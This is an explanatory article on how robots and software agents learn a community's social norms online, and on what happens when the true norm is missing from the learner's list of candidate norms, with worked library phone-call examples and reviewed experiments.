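# Learning social norms online when the list of candidate norms can grow

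## Norms, candidate norms and learning one observation at a time

Social norms are the rules, often unwritten, by which a community marks behaviour as required, permitted or forbidden. They cover theft and broken promises, and also how close to stand to someone in conversation and how loudly to talk (*The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020). A norm learner is a robot or computer program that works out a community's norms by watching or questioning its members. Most of the research comes from the study of multi-agent systems, in which many autonomous programs act in a shared environment. *Norm mining, identification, and detection* (Alcaraz, Mualla and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies and found gaps in how well the methods scale and adapt. Most norm learners score a list of possible norms that their designers fixed before learning began, so they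 cannot learn a norm that is missing from the list. A learner that can extend its list while it runs may find that norm, but extending the list creates some new problems.

Writing a community's norms in by hand is rarely practical. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reading the Room* that these norms are vast in number, change quickly and are often arbitrary, with dress and language conventions as their examples. Current language models don't reliably pick norms up either. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed models as newcomers in a simulated community with a hidden, deliberately silly rule, such as a zone that nobody may enter or a zigzag queue. The best model, Claude Opus 5, finished its task without breaking the rule in 55.3% of test episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 44.0%, but 90.7% when the experimenters told it the rule, which suggests that it struggled mostly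 with finding the rule rather than obeying it.

### Obligations, prohibitions and permissions

A norm is a rule, shared in a community, that makes a behaviour required, permitted or forbidden in some context. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle (2017), in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, write a norm as an expression that combines an operator (obligatory, forbidden or permissible), a context, and an action or state. In a library, being quiet is obligatory, yelling is forbidden and reading is permissible. People can judge the same action differently in different contexts. When asked whether talking was permitted, 42% of people agreed for a pictured library and everyone agreed for a boardroom.

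The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out a traditional scheme in which one of these operators is enough to define the rest. If O*p* means "*p* is obligatory", then *p* is forbidden exactly when O(not *p*) holds, and permitted exactly when O(not *p*) does not hold. "Callers must use the lobby" and "callers must not use any place except the lobby" are therefore the same norm.

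In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) accept the equivalence but keep separate formats for prohibitions and obligations for convenience. A prohibition rules out an effect at all times, while an obligation has a trigger and a deadline. For example, a cleaner who finds the river more than 30% polluted must clean it within 20 steps.

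The word "permission" has a weak and a strong sense. In the weak sense, anything that no norm forbids is permitted, so a learner that knows all the prohibitions also knows these permissions. A strong permission is an explicit exception to another norm. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021) uses the strong sense in a simulated task where a robot arm moves coloured blocks between zones. One norm requires the arm to put a block in zone 2 if it has just put a red block in zone 1, but a permission attached to that norm lets square blocks go to zone 3 instead. A learner has to learn such an exception just as it learns any other norm.

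All these are regulative norms, which direct behaviour. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, distinguishes them from constitutive norms, which define what counts as what, for example that taking an item from a shop without paying counts as stealing. Methods for learning regulative norms usually assume the constitutive ones are already known. A robot learning where people may make phone calls already needs some way to decide whether whispering into a headset counts as a phone call.

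Unlike laws of nature, norms can be broken, and unlike habits, the community considers it wrong to break them. This second difference is hard to observe. Visitors may phone from the lobby because a rule requires it, or because the reception is better there. Li and colleagues define a norm as a public classification of behaviour backed by observable sanctions. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents learn from conduct alone, without any sanctions, and sometimes mistake a regularity for a rule. For instance, they came to believe that nobody may move while the river is more than 55% dirty, because regular cleaning kept it from ever getting that dirty. It seems best to treat sanctions as strong evidence of a norm but not as part of the definition, since an observer sees no sanctions when everybody obeys.

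### Learning a community's norms and designing new ones

Norm identification and norm synthesis are different research problems, though they have similar names and sometimes share techniques. The aim of norm identification is to find the norms that people in a community actually hold, including pointless ones. Norm synthesis means creating norms to achieve a goal, such as avoiding collisions or resolving conflicts, and it succeeds if the norms work. Morris-Martin and De Vos, for example, describe a framework in which special "synthesiser" agents write new norms or revise old ones when other agents request a change.

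The word "online" can be confusing here because it also describes programs that design norms. IRON, a mechanism that Rodriguez-Aguilar, Wooldridge and Vasconcelos proposed with co-authors, performs "on-line" norm synthesis, which means that it designs norms while the system runs rather than discovering existing ones. A program that designs norms and a program that identifies them may both add to a list of norms as they run, but only the second program's list must fit the evidence of what the community already requires.

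### Weighing a candidate against no norm

A candidate norm is a possible norm that the learner is scoring against evidence. The learner usually scores it with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. The prior is the probability that the learner gives to a candidate before an observation. The likelihood is the probability of the observation if that candidate were in force. The posterior, the candidate's probability after the observation, equals the prior times the likelihood, divided by the overall probability of the observation. The posterior then becomes the prior for the next observation.

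The division is a problem because calculating the overall probability of an observation requires a complete set of hypotheses of which exactly one is true. Norms do not form such a set, since several can hold at once and different norms can have the same effect. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a traveller who can get from *a* to *d* only through *b* or through *c*. A norm against going to *b* then has the same consequences as a norm requiring *c*.

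They avoid the division by working with odds. For each candidate the learner tracks how many times more probable it is than the hypothesis that no norm holds, a number called here the odds against no norm. Odds of 4 make the candidate four times as probable as the absence of any norm, and odds of 0.5 make it half as probable. The overall probability of the observation enters both sides of the comparison and cancels, which leaves

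new odds = old odds × p(observation | candidate) ÷ p(observation | no norm).

No other candidate appears in the formula, so a learner can add a new candidate to its list without changing the odds of those already there.

Sanctions fit into the same formula. In their experiments, Cranefield and colleagues assumed that observers notice 99% of violations and sanction 99% of those they notice, and that any step has a 1% chance of being followed by a punishment unrelated to norms. Punishment therefore follows a violation with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98, and follows an innocent step with probability 0.01. If a step would violate a candidate norm, seeing it punished multiplies the odds of that norm by about 98. Seeing someone comply without being punished changes the odds far less, but such observations are usually much more common.

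Learning is online when the learner updates after each observation instead of waiting for a complete dataset. Applying the odds formula repeatedly does this with little computation and memory. The learner stores one number per candidate norm, multiplies it after each observation and can then discard the observation. The order of the observations doesn't affect the result. But Sarathy and colleagues, who keep an uncertainty interval for each norm instead of a single probability, blend the old values with the new evidence using adjustable weights, so recent observations can count for more. They had in mind a robot walking from the library stacks into a boardroom while evidence keeps arriving and the context changes.

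Learning online and being able to add candidate norms are separate abilities, and few learners have both. Cranefield and colleagues (2016) use a fixed set of candidates and update after every observed journey. Cranefield and Dhiman search an unlimited supply of candidates, but they run the search on a whole batch of observations collected beforehand and leave incremental learning to future work.

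### The active list, the norm language and the vocabulary

"The learner can acquire new norms" may mean any of three things, and they differ a good deal in difficulty.

The active list holds the candidate norms that the learner is scoring at a given moment. The norm language is the grammar that determines which norms the learner can express, whether or not it is scoring them. The grammar's vocabulary consists of the actions, objects, roles and contexts that a norm can mention. In machine learning, the set of explanations a learner can consider is called the "hypothesis space", a term that may refer to the active list or to the whole norm language.

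In a small enough system, the list can hold every norm the language can express. In 2016, Cranefield and colleagues ran experiments with six types of rule about routes through a network, such as "never visit this node" or "after this node, go next to that one". Filling in the nodes gave 1,932 candidates, and the learner scored every one. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan generated 68 candidates from a set of predicates and numerical thresholds. Cranefield and Dhiman let conditions nest without limit, so their language contains infinitely many norms and no active list could hold them all.

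Their world of blocks also gives a clear example of each kind of growth. Its vocabulary has three colours (red, green and blue), three shapes and three zones.

- **The active list grows** when a learner that has been scoring only rules about red blocks adds "no green blocks in zone 1". The grammar could express that norm all along.
- **The norm language grows** when the grammar gains a new construction. Cranefield and Dhiman let obligations carry conditions about earlier moves but kept prohibitions unconditional. With one more grammar rule, "no green block in zone 1 straight after a red one" becomes expressible, in the old words.
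- **The vocabulary grows** when a yellow block turns up and the learner acquires a symbol for yellow.

Growth at one level only partly carries over to the others. A new colour word such as "yellow" enlarges the norm language at once, because every construction with a slot for a colour now accepts it. But a new word or construction affects the active list only when the learner admits a candidate that uses it. Lengthening the list takes computation, while a new construction requires a person or program to devise it and define what counts as a violation. A robot can use a new word only if its sensors can identify what the word stands for.

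### Phone calls in a library

For example, suppose a robot in a library watches where visitors take phone calls. The three possible places are the reading room, the desk and the lobby. The robot sees one call at a time and notes only the place. Nobody scolds a visitor for calling, and where one visitor calls doesn't affect where the next one does.

If no norm governs phone calls, each place has probability 1/3. If there is a norm, 10% of calls ignore it and fall at random among the three places. This share is the non-compliance rate, and the robot knows it. The other 90% comply, and compliant callers spread evenly over the places that the norm leaves open. The robot has two candidates in view:

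- N1: no calls in the reading room.
- N2: calls only in the lobby.

The likelihood of a call in a given place follows the formula that Cranefield and Dhiman use, a weighted average of callers who ignore the norm and callers who heed it:

p(place | norm) = 0.1 × p(place | no norm) + 0.9 × p(place | norm, compliant caller).

With no norm, the probability of a call in the lobby is 1/3, or 0.333. Under N1, a compliant caller picks the lobby half the time, so the probability is 0.1 × 1/3 + 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.483. Under N2, a compliant caller always picks the lobby, so it is 0.1 × 1/3 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.933. The probabilities for the other places are calculated the same way.

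| Place of the call | No norm | N1 | N2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading room | 0.333 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Desk | 0.333 | 0.483 | 0.033 |
| Lobby | 0.333 | 0.483 | 0.933 |

Dividing each entry by the no-norm figure in its row gives the factor by which one call changes the odds. Either kind of call multiplies the odds of N1 by 1.45. A lobby call multiplies the odds of N2 by 2.8, and a desk call cuts them to a tenth. If both candidates start at odds of 0.5, the value that Cranefield and colleagues gave every norm in their experiments, then after one lobby call the odds are 0.73 for N1 and 1.4 for N2. If the next call comes from the desk, the odds of N1 rise to 1.05 and those of N2 fall to 0.14. It would then take three more lobby calls to bring the odds of N2 back to 1.4 or above.

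If the non-compliance rate were zero instead of 10%, a single call in the reading room would have probability zero under both norms and would rule them out permanently. The rate also differs from the share of calls that violate a norm. A third of the callers who ignore N1 end up in the reading room and break it. The rest happen to call from places that N1 allows, so only about 3% of all calls violate it.

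N2 forbids everything that N1 forbids, including phoning in the reading room, and also forbids phoning at the desk. The two norms are therefore logically compatible. For scoring, however, each candidate is treated as the hypothesis that it is the only norm in force. Cranefield and colleagues make this simplification, as do Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan.

To get to N2, a robot that started with only N1 on its active list must first detect that N1 explains the calls badly. It then generates candidates that might explain them better, from its grammar, from counterexamples, or with help from people or a language model. It gives each candidate it admits a starting weight, and keeps what it has already learned stable as the list grows. Finally, it tests whether the longer list has brought its behaviour closer to the library's actual norms.

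## Learning from a fixed list of norms, and what the list leaves out

A learner with a fixed list of norms remains like the library robot before it discovers N2, but it can still do fairly well in small worlds. Three learners show how well. One learns from routes through a network, another from people's judgments about a library and a boardroom, and the third from the behaviour of simulated neighbours who share an orchard and a river.

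### Routes and punishments

The learner that Cranefield and colleagues built watches travellers cross a graph, which is a set of places joined by links. Alcaraz still lists their method in 2026 among the ways to test whether a candidate norm exists. Its norm language has three forms of obligation, each with a matching prohibition:

- The traveller must visit a given place at some point, or must never visit it.
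- On reaching one place, the traveller must go next to a particular neighbouring place, or must not.
- After reaching one place, the traveller must visit another later on, or must never do so.

An observation is a path and a record of the points where somebody signalled disapproval. For each candidate norm, the learner marks the points where the path would violate it, then updates the odds once for the punishments and once for the route. For the route update, the learner needs the traveller's destination and the routes that lead there, so that it can estimate how often people who heed the norm would take this one. The probability of a path is then a weighted average over compliant and non-compliant travellers, as it was for the library's callers.

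The compliance rate was 99% in most of the experiments. In the earlier example, a traveller must pass through *b* or *c*, and a candidate norm forbids *b*. With no norm, either trip has probability 0.5. Under the norm, the trip through *c* has probability 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995, so observing it roughly doubles the odds that the norm exists. Observing a trip through *b* divides those odds by 100.

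If somebody punishes the trip through *b*, the punishment multiplies the odds that *b* is forbidden by about 98. This almost cancels the update from the trip itself, which would rarely happen if *b* were forbidden and 99% of the community complied. With 30% non-compliance, the trip and its punishment together would multiply the odds by about 29. This is consistent with the experiments, where punishments made more difference when violations were common.

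The experiments used a random graph of 35 places and seven true norms. Since norms can overlap, Cranefield and colleagues judged the learner by its behaviour and not by the norms it named. Behavioural precision is the share of the learner's own journeys that comply with the true norms. Behavioural recall is the share of truly compliant journeys that the learner allows itself. In a comparison with two older methods, the learner obeyed the 18 candidates with the highest odds, even any that were less likely than no norm at all. One older method mines the events that precede punishments, and the other looks for places that travellers always reach or always avoid. These are the averages over 50 runs, after 20 observations:

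| Method | Precision, 1% violations | Recall, 1% violations | Precision, 30% violations | Recall, 30% violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian odds | 64.8% | 95.5% | 67.4% | 85.1% |
| Mining punished events | 45.0% | 5.2% | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| Recognising plans | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The older methods adopted so many restrictive norms that they ruled out nearly every legitimate journey. The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian learner, because the true norms came from its own norm language. Even so, about a third of its journeys broke a true norm, although every true norm was on its list. At 1% violations, precision was already 62.6% after one observation, and the next 19 hardly improved it. They did improve recall, which rose from 43.2%.

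### Intervals for a library and a boardroom

A learner that tracks odds needs a starting value for every candidate norm. Sarathy and colleagues avoid choosing one by giving each norm an uncertainty interval, a pair of numbers between 0 and 1. The lower number is the support for the norm so far, and the upper number is the most support it could still have, which is 1 minus the support for its negation. An interval of [0, 1] means complete ignorance, while [0.5, 0.5] means plenty of evidence, split evenly.

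The intervals come from Dempster-Shafer theory, a way of combining uncertain evidence. It allows evidence to support a group of possibilities without dividing that support among them. Writing Bel for the lower number and Pl for the upper one, the learner first works out what an observation *d* implies about a norm N:

Bel(N | d) = Bel(N and d) ÷ [Bel(N and d) + Pl(d without N)]

Pl(N | d) = Pl(N and d) ÷ [Pl(N and d) + Bel(d without N)]

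It then blends these values with the old ones:

new Bel(N) = p1 × old Bel(N) + p2 × Bel(N | d)

new Pl(N) = p1 × old Pl(N) + p2 × Pl(N | d)

The weights p1 and p2 add up to 1, so a larger p2 gives the latest evidence more influence.

Suppose p1 is 0.9 and p2 is 0.1, and the learner asks people whether talking is permitted. A clear yes counts as [1, 1] and a clear no as [0, 0]. Starting from [0, 1], a yes moves the interval to [0.1, 1], and a no after that moves it to [0.09, 0.9]. Each clear answer, yes or no, narrows the interval by a tenth, so its width reflects how much evidence has arrived. Its position reflects which answer the evidence favours.

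The list is built more deeply into the interval-based method than into the odds method, because each hypothesis assigns true or false to every listed norm. With 14 norms there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 hypotheses, and each added norm doubles that number, which makes the method awkward to extend.

In the test, two simulated robots moved from a library into a boardroom, learning six permissions for each room. For observations, they used human participants' judgments of whether each action was permitted in a pictured scene. One robot always identified its room with certainty, while the other was uncertain near the door.

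| Permission | People who agreed | Robot sure of the room | Robot unsure near the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking in the library | 42% | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
| Talking in the boardroom | 100% | [0.62, 1.0] | [0.69, 0.91] |
| Walking in the library | 91% | [0.57, 0.94] | [0.45, 0.67] |
| Walking in the boardroom | 32% | [0.21, 0.57] | [0.33, 0.55] |
| Using computers in the library | 95% | [0.60, 0.96] | [0.36, 0.98] |
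| Using computers in the boardroom | no data | [0, 1] | [0.13, 0.99] |

All of the first robot's intervals contain the human figure. The second robot's intervals for talking and walking are narrower, but none of the four contains it. That robot counted what it saw near the door towards both rooms. This gave it more evidence for each room, which narrowed the intervals, but some of that evidence belonged to the other room, which made them inaccurate. These were single runs on survey answers, so they show that the method can keep two contexts apart, but not how well it would work when watching real visitors.

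The interval [0, 1] for computers in the boardroom correctly records that the first robot had no evidence. But the robot has that interval only because its designers listed that permission. They didn't list phone calls, so the robot has no interval for them.

### Sixty-eight candidates and five real norms

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested a learner in a richer world, where agents eat apples, own territory and clean a river. The learner watched three experienced agents (a cleaner, a farmer and an "egalitarian"). For each of its 68 candidate norms, it used planning to calculate how valuable each action would be to an agent that followed only that norm. It assumed that agents choose actions with probability proportional to *e* raised to that value. An action that breaks a norm carries a penalty of 1, which makes it about 2.7 times less likely than an otherwise equal action that complies.

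Each candidate norm started with a probability of 0.05, and the learner adopted it when that reached 0.95. The odds in the norm's favour therefore had to rise 361-fold, from 1 to 19 to 19 to 1. When the experienced agents practised five norms, the learner reached a recall of 0.83 and a precision of 0.32 after 300 steps, averaged over 13 runs. It found about four of the five real norms and adopted about nine others that nobody was deliberately following. These figures aren't comparable with those of Cranefield and colleagues because they count norms, not journeys.

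With only one real norm, precision fell to 0.06. The averages imply that the learner adopted roughly nine to twelve false norms whether the agents practised one norm or five. Precision seems to improve with more real norms mainly because there are more to find. More observation didn't eliminate the false norms. With five real norms, precision was 0.47 and recall 0.25 after 75 steps, and over the rest of the run recall rose while precision fell.

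Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call this "over-learning" and found two main causes when they inspected the runs. One is that agents may avoid a situation for reasons unrelated to any rule about it, as with the supposed ban on moving when the river is very dirty. The other is overlap between candidate norms. The list contains 21 cleaning obligations, one for each combination of three roles and seven pollution thresholds between 30% and 60%. A cleaner who starts work at 30% also satisfies the obligations that begin at 35% or 40%. The learner updates each candidate separately, so when one obligation explains the cleaning well, the others still get just as much credit for it. Controlling these overlaps becomes more important as a list grows.

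The two causes aren't equally harmful. An agent that must clean at 30% loses nothing by also believing that it must clean at 40%, since the first obligation covers the second. But an agent that wrongly believes it may not move will stand still for no reason. Low precision in norms can therefore overstate the harm to the agent's behaviour, depending on which false norms it has learned.

The learner also missed a real norm, the farmer's obligation to pay the cleaner in apples. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed, so the learner often inferred that the obligation didn't exist. After 300 steps, it gave the obligation an average probability of only 0.4.

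A norm can be on the list and still die out. In another experiment, novices replaced six agents one at a time as their limited lifespans ended, and each novice had to learn the norms from the others. A ban on over-picking apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations died out even at 600. Agents had fewer chances to learn the obligations because each applied to a role that only two agents held.

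Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that the way agents chose norms to obey also contributed. Every 10 steps, each agent drew a new set of norms at random according to its beliefs. An agent can comply with a ban on picking apples for just those 10 steps, but an obligation such as cleaning the river may take longer to carry out. If the next draw left the obligation out, the agent abandoned the job partway through. An agent that gave an obligation probability 0.8 would include it in two successive draws only 64% of the time. Other agents then saw fewer completed jobs, so they believed in the obligation less and drew it less often. This account is plausible, but the experiment didn't separate the effect of random draws from that of having fewer agents to learn from.

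A later healthcare study, *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (Li, Petruchik and colleagues, 2024), got much clearer results from a shorter list. It explicitly assumes that agents know every possible norm. In each run, agents scored two real protocols from a vertigo clinic and six decoys drawn from a pool of 30. After 5,000 steps, their average belief was 0.87 that doctors must use three standard tests and 0.80 that they must attend teaching sessions, the two highest values on the list. But the simulation rewarded agents for following the two real protocols and penalised them for violations. The agents therefore learned from rewards as well as from other people's behaviour, and an observer in a real community usually has no such rewards.

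### What a fixed list makes easier

One advantage of fixing the list is that the candidates' scores are comparable. If every candidate has been on the list from the start, all of them have been scored on the same observations, and the ratio of two candidates' odds shows which explains the record better. A candidate that joins after six calls hasn't been scored on those calls, so its odds aren't comparable with the others' unless the learner adjusts for this.

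An odds learner also does the same amount of computation for each observation no matter how long it has been running, so a designer can check beforehand that the robot's processor will keep up.

Suppose one norm governs behaviour, it is on the list with starting odds above zero, and the observations are independent. If every rival predicts a different pattern of behaviour, the learner will find the true norm, because its odds against each rival grow without limit as evidence comes in. If two norms predict exactly the same behaviour, as avoiding *b* and going to *c* do when these are the only ways through, the learner cannot tell them apart however much it observes. This may not matter for a robot that only needs to behave properly.

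In practice these conditions rarely hold exactly. Cranefield and colleagues had seven norms in force and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan had five, but their learners scored each candidate as though it were the only one. The list included every real norm but not the full explanation, that several were in force at once.

### When the true norm is missing

In the library example, callers are following N2, "calls only in the lobby". The robot lists only "no norm" and N1, "no calls in the reading room", and gives N1 odds of 0.5. It then sees six calls in a row from the lobby. Each call multiplies the odds of N1 by 1.45, so they end at 0.5 × 1.45⁶, or about 4.6 to 1, and the robot now favors N1 over "no norm".

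If N2 had been on the list with the same starting odds, the six calls would have raised its odds to about 241 to 1. The calls are about 52 times more probable under N2 than under N1, but the learner never makes this comparison because N2 isn't on the list. The odds for N1 are correct, since N1 explains the calls better than no norm does, but they don't measure whether N1 explains them well.

More evidence won't fix this. When the truth is missing from its list, a Bayesian learner settles on the listed hypothesis closest to the truth. "Closest" has an exact meaning here. If *q*(x) is the true probability of observation x and *p*(x) is the probability that a hypothesis gives it, the distance is

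D(q, p) = sum over x of q(x) × ln[q(x) ÷ p(x)].

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average log probability a learner loses per observation by predicting with *p* when the observations follow *q*. It is zero only when *p* and *q* match.

The result follows from the odds formula. Each call adds ln[p(call | N1) ÷ p(call | no norm)] to the logarithm of the odds of N1. Over many independent calls, the average addition approaches D(q, no norm) − D(q, N1). If N1 is closer to the truth, this difference is positive and the odds grow exponentially. The same argument applies to any pair of listed hypotheses, so the closest one eventually becomes far more probable than any other. If two are equally close, the learner may never settle between them.

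In the library, the distance from the truth is 0.807 for "no norm" and 0.525 for N1. Because of this 0.282 difference, a typical call multiplies the odds of N1 by about 1.33. After 100 calls, the odds would typically be around 900 billion to one, but N1 would still be 0.525 from the truth.

The robot therefore makes half its own calls from the desk if it chooses evenly between the places that N1 allows. Its behavioural recall is 100%, because it permits itself every call that N2 permits, but its precision is 50%. Neither figure changes as the number of calls increases from six to six thousand.

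The closest hypothesis on the list may also be "no norm". Suppose the real rule were "no calls at the desk". About half the calls would then come from the reading room, and each of these would divide the odds of N1 by ten. The robot would become almost certain that the library had no rule about phone calls, and it would make a third of its own calls from the desk.

The best candidate on a list can look impressive even when compliance with it is low. In *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database*, Murali, Patnaik and Cranefield (2020) scored 1,640 candidate norms on 513,906 sequences of dealings between pairs of governments, taken from a year of news reports. The highest-scoring candidate was an obligation to consult the other country. Its log odds relative to no norm were 75,355, although the countries complied with it in only 22.5% of the sequences and other countries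 rarely sanctioned violations.

If the logarithms are natural, the score amounts to a factor of only about 1.16 per sequence. The total is enormous because there were half a million sequences. It is strong evidence that the obligation improves on the model without norms, but governments may simply consult each other a lot without being obliged to. Murali and colleagues describe the work as a first step that social scientists need to check. The score also doesn't show whether a norm outside the list would have done better. They left out obligations with deadlines, partly because including them would have made the list much longer. Ten possible deadlines for each of the 820 obligations would have taken it from 1,640 candidates to 9,020.

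### New places bring new behaviours

A missing norm would matter less if the same few behaviours came up everywhere. *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017) provides some evidence on this from two experiments with people. In the first, 100 participants each saw photographs of four everyday scenes from a set of eight, which included a library, a beach, a boardroom and a jogging path. They had 60 seconds per picture to type actions. Some participants listed what one is allowed to do there, others listed what one is not allowed to do, and the rest listed what one is supposed to do.

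The researchers took the seven most common answers for each scene and type of norm. Of the top prescribed actions, meaning those people are supposed to perform, 95% came up in only one scene, as did 84% of the top permitted actions. If designers had compiled a robot's list from the top prescribed actions in seven scenes, the list would lack, on average, between six and seven of the top seven in the eighth. For example, people compiling rules for a beach would not think to include checking out a book, which is an obvious thing to do in a library.

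The second experiment gave less stark results. For each scene, 360 participants judged 14 actions, seven from that scene's own top answers and seven that had been top answers elsewhere. For permissions, they accepted 97.2% of the scene's own actions but also 66.1% of those from other scenes. The rate for actions from other scenes was 43% in the library and 75% on the jogging path. A robot that carried its permissions over from other places would therefore be right about two times in three, which is much better than knowing nothing, but people would still find that many mistakes annoying.

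The two findings measure different things. The first is about which actions come to mind, and an action can be permitted without anyone mentioning it. Walking wasn't among the library's top seven permitted actions, but 91% agreed that it was allowed there. The researchers also counted similar answers such as "listening" and "listening to music" as different actions, which makes scenes look more distinctive than they are. The data therefore show that the actions people think of first in a new setting are mostly ones that a list compiled elsewhere would lack, but not that 95% of a community's norms are unique to one place. The robot already has the word for some of these actions, such as walking, and needs only a new candidate norm, but for others it also needs new vocabulary.

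### Would a longer list be enough?

One could reply that the designers should have written a longer list. Updating a candidate takes little computation, so perhaps a learner could score every possible norm, as it can in a small, closed world like the network of 35 places.

The reply is more plausible than it may first seem. With a vocabulary of 100 actions and 50 context features, forbidding each action under every combination of one, two or three features gives about 2.1 million prohibitions, which an ordinary computer can store and score.

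A long list also doesn't have to make the learner adopt many false norms by chance. If no norm is in force and the learner's model of ordinary behaviour is right, the chance that a given candidate's odds ever rise by a factor of K is at most 1 in K. A list a thousand times longer therefore needs an adoption threshold a thousand times higher to protect equally well against chance adoptions. In the library, 19 more compliant calls would be enough for N1 to clear the higher threshold. This guarantee holds only if the model of ordinary behaviour is right, though, and the false norms that Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan found came from regularities and overlaps that their model didn't account for. With a longer list, such errors can lead the learner to adopt more false norms.

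The reply is much weaker when several norms hold at once, because a learner then has to score sets of norms to weigh combinations properly. Two million candidates form about two trillion pairs. Even the 68 candidates of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan form more than 10 million sets of five, and about 3 × 10²⁰ sets in all. They considered the exact calculation intractable and updated each norm separately instead, which allowed overlapping norms to share credit. With an infinite norm language, like the one for the world of blocks, the learner can't list every norm and has to search the grammar instead.

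Arbitrary norms are also hard to list in advance. Wynn and colleagues placed a newcomer in a group of language-model agents who debate exam questions. The others replied "No response." unless the newcomer followed a hidden norm, such as writing more than 400 words or replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". There are about eight billion seven-letter strings, and each could replace any ordinary word, so listing all such norms would be impractical. Yet a few messages from the group are enough to suggest the right one.

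Adding a single template with open blanks, such as "replace this word with that one", would mean the list is no longer fixed, because the learner would have to generate candidate norms as it goes by filling in the blanks from what it observes.

Language models can be used to test how much a very large space of possible norms helps. In NormGym, each model keeps a written statement of what it believes the norm to be, so it can express any of the 50 hidden norms that Li and colleagues devised. The models' poor use of the evidence held them back. They learned something from sanctions on their own behaviour but made little use of what happened to others, although they saw every agent's moves and sanctions. Wynn and colleagues got a similar result when they gave newcomers a record of the last ten debates and no other help. Even with a frontier model, the newcomers largely failed to follow the norm.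 They did considerably better when a separate component compared their drafts with the group's messages and edited the drafts to fit, though the results varied a lot with the kind of norm and the model.

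## Noticing that a norm is missing from the list

The library robot will look for N2 only if it has some sign that N1 isn't good enough. The odds don't provide one, because they only compare N1 with "no norm". The robot also needs an absolute measure of how probable its observations would be if its best candidate were true, which statisticians call a predictive check.

If N1 holds, each call comes from the lobby with probability 0.483, so six lobby calls in a row have probability 0.483⁶, or about 0.013. With no norm, the probability is 0.0014. The record is therefore very unlikely under both explanations on the list, although the odds favour N1 by 4.6 to 1. Under N2, which is not on the list, the probability would be 0.66.

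A small probability isn't suspicious in itself. Under N1, any particular mixture of six desk and lobby calls, such as lobby, desk, desk, lobby, desk, lobby, also has probability 0.013, and nobody would find it odd. The robot therefore has to choose in advance what to measure, here the number of lobby calls, and add up the probabilities of all results at least as extreme as the one it saw. Six out of six is the most extreme count, so the total is still 0.013. If six desk calls would have seemed just as odd, the robot should double this to 0.026.

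A failed check also doesn't show which part of the explanation is wrong. The figure of 0.013 assumes that callers who obey N1 split evenly between the desk and the lobby. If 80% of them preferred the lobby for its phone reception, six lobby calls in a row would have probability 0.18, and N1 could be the only norm in force.

### Choosing a threshold

The robot needs a threshold below which it starts looking for new candidate norms. In an unbroken run of lobby calls, a threshold of 0.05 triggers the search at the fifth call, 0.01 at the seventh, and 0.001 at the tenth.

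The best threshold for the alarm depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A false alarm wastes a search and adds a few candidates that the robot has to score. If the alarm is late, the robot keeps making half its own calls from the desk, against the library's norm. The alarm only starts a search, and the robot still needs evidence for a new candidate before adopting it, so this threshold can be much looser than the one for adopting a norm.

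But the threshold is the false-alarm rate of a single check, and an online learner may check after every observation. Suppose N1 is the only norm, and the robot checks the last six calls after each new one. On average, it will see its first run of six lobby calls after about 150 calls. Even if it only checks separate blocks of six calls, the chance of at least one such run in 50 blocks is 47%.

The robot can make its threshold stricter as the number of checks grows, or it can compare N1 with a flexible model that involves no norm. For example, a counting model can give each place a probability proportional to one plus the number of calls seen there so far, so that no place starts at zero. The robot raises the alarm when the calls become 20 times more probable under the counting model than under N1. The same guarantee that limits chance adoptions then keeps the risk of a false alarm to at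 most 1 in 20, however often the robot checks, provided that N1's probabilities are right. An unbroken run of lobby calls sets off this alarm at the tenth call, five calls later than a single check at 0.05, which doesn't protect against repeated checking.

### Counterexamples, sanctions and avoided options

Some learners use a simpler test than computing a probability. Wynn and colleagues prompt a newcomer to check whether every message from the group satisfies its current guess at the norm and every message of its own violates it. If the newcomer finds a counterexample, it has to work out what is wrong with the guess before revising it. The guess may, for example, be too broad, too narrow, or about the right feature in the wrong place. This test works well if the group never violates its own norms. In the library, about 3% of calls violate N1 even when it is in force, so 20 calls have a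 49% chance of including a counterexample to a true norm.

Sanctions can give a much stronger signal than ordinary behaviour. Cranefield and colleagues assumed that punishment follows an innocent step only 1% of the time. Suppose no listed norm forbids phoning from the library desk, but librarians scold three of the five visitors who do it. If the listed norms were the only ones, the probability of this would be about 1 in 100,000. The scolding also shows which behaviour the missing norm is about. But sanctions depend on violations, and *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) argues that learning from violation signals is difficult, if not impossible, when agents mostly comply. It proposes watching compliant agents instead.

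Compliant behaviour reveals a norm when people avoid something they would otherwise be likely to do. Scobee and Sastry (2019) formalise this idea in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goals or limits from its behaviour. They start with a model of how people would behave if nothing were off limits, then look for places, actions or features that never appear in the recorded behaviour.

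Suppose a fraction *p* of routes would pass through a certain spot in the unrestricted model. If no observed route goes there, ruling the spot out multiplies the probability of each observed route by 1 ÷ (1 − *p*). With 20 observed routes, their combined probability rises by a factor of about 27,000 if *p* is 40%, but only 1.2 if *p* is 1%. Scobee and Sastry's method missed a ban on one diagonal move in a simulated grid because hardly any routes would have included that move anyway.

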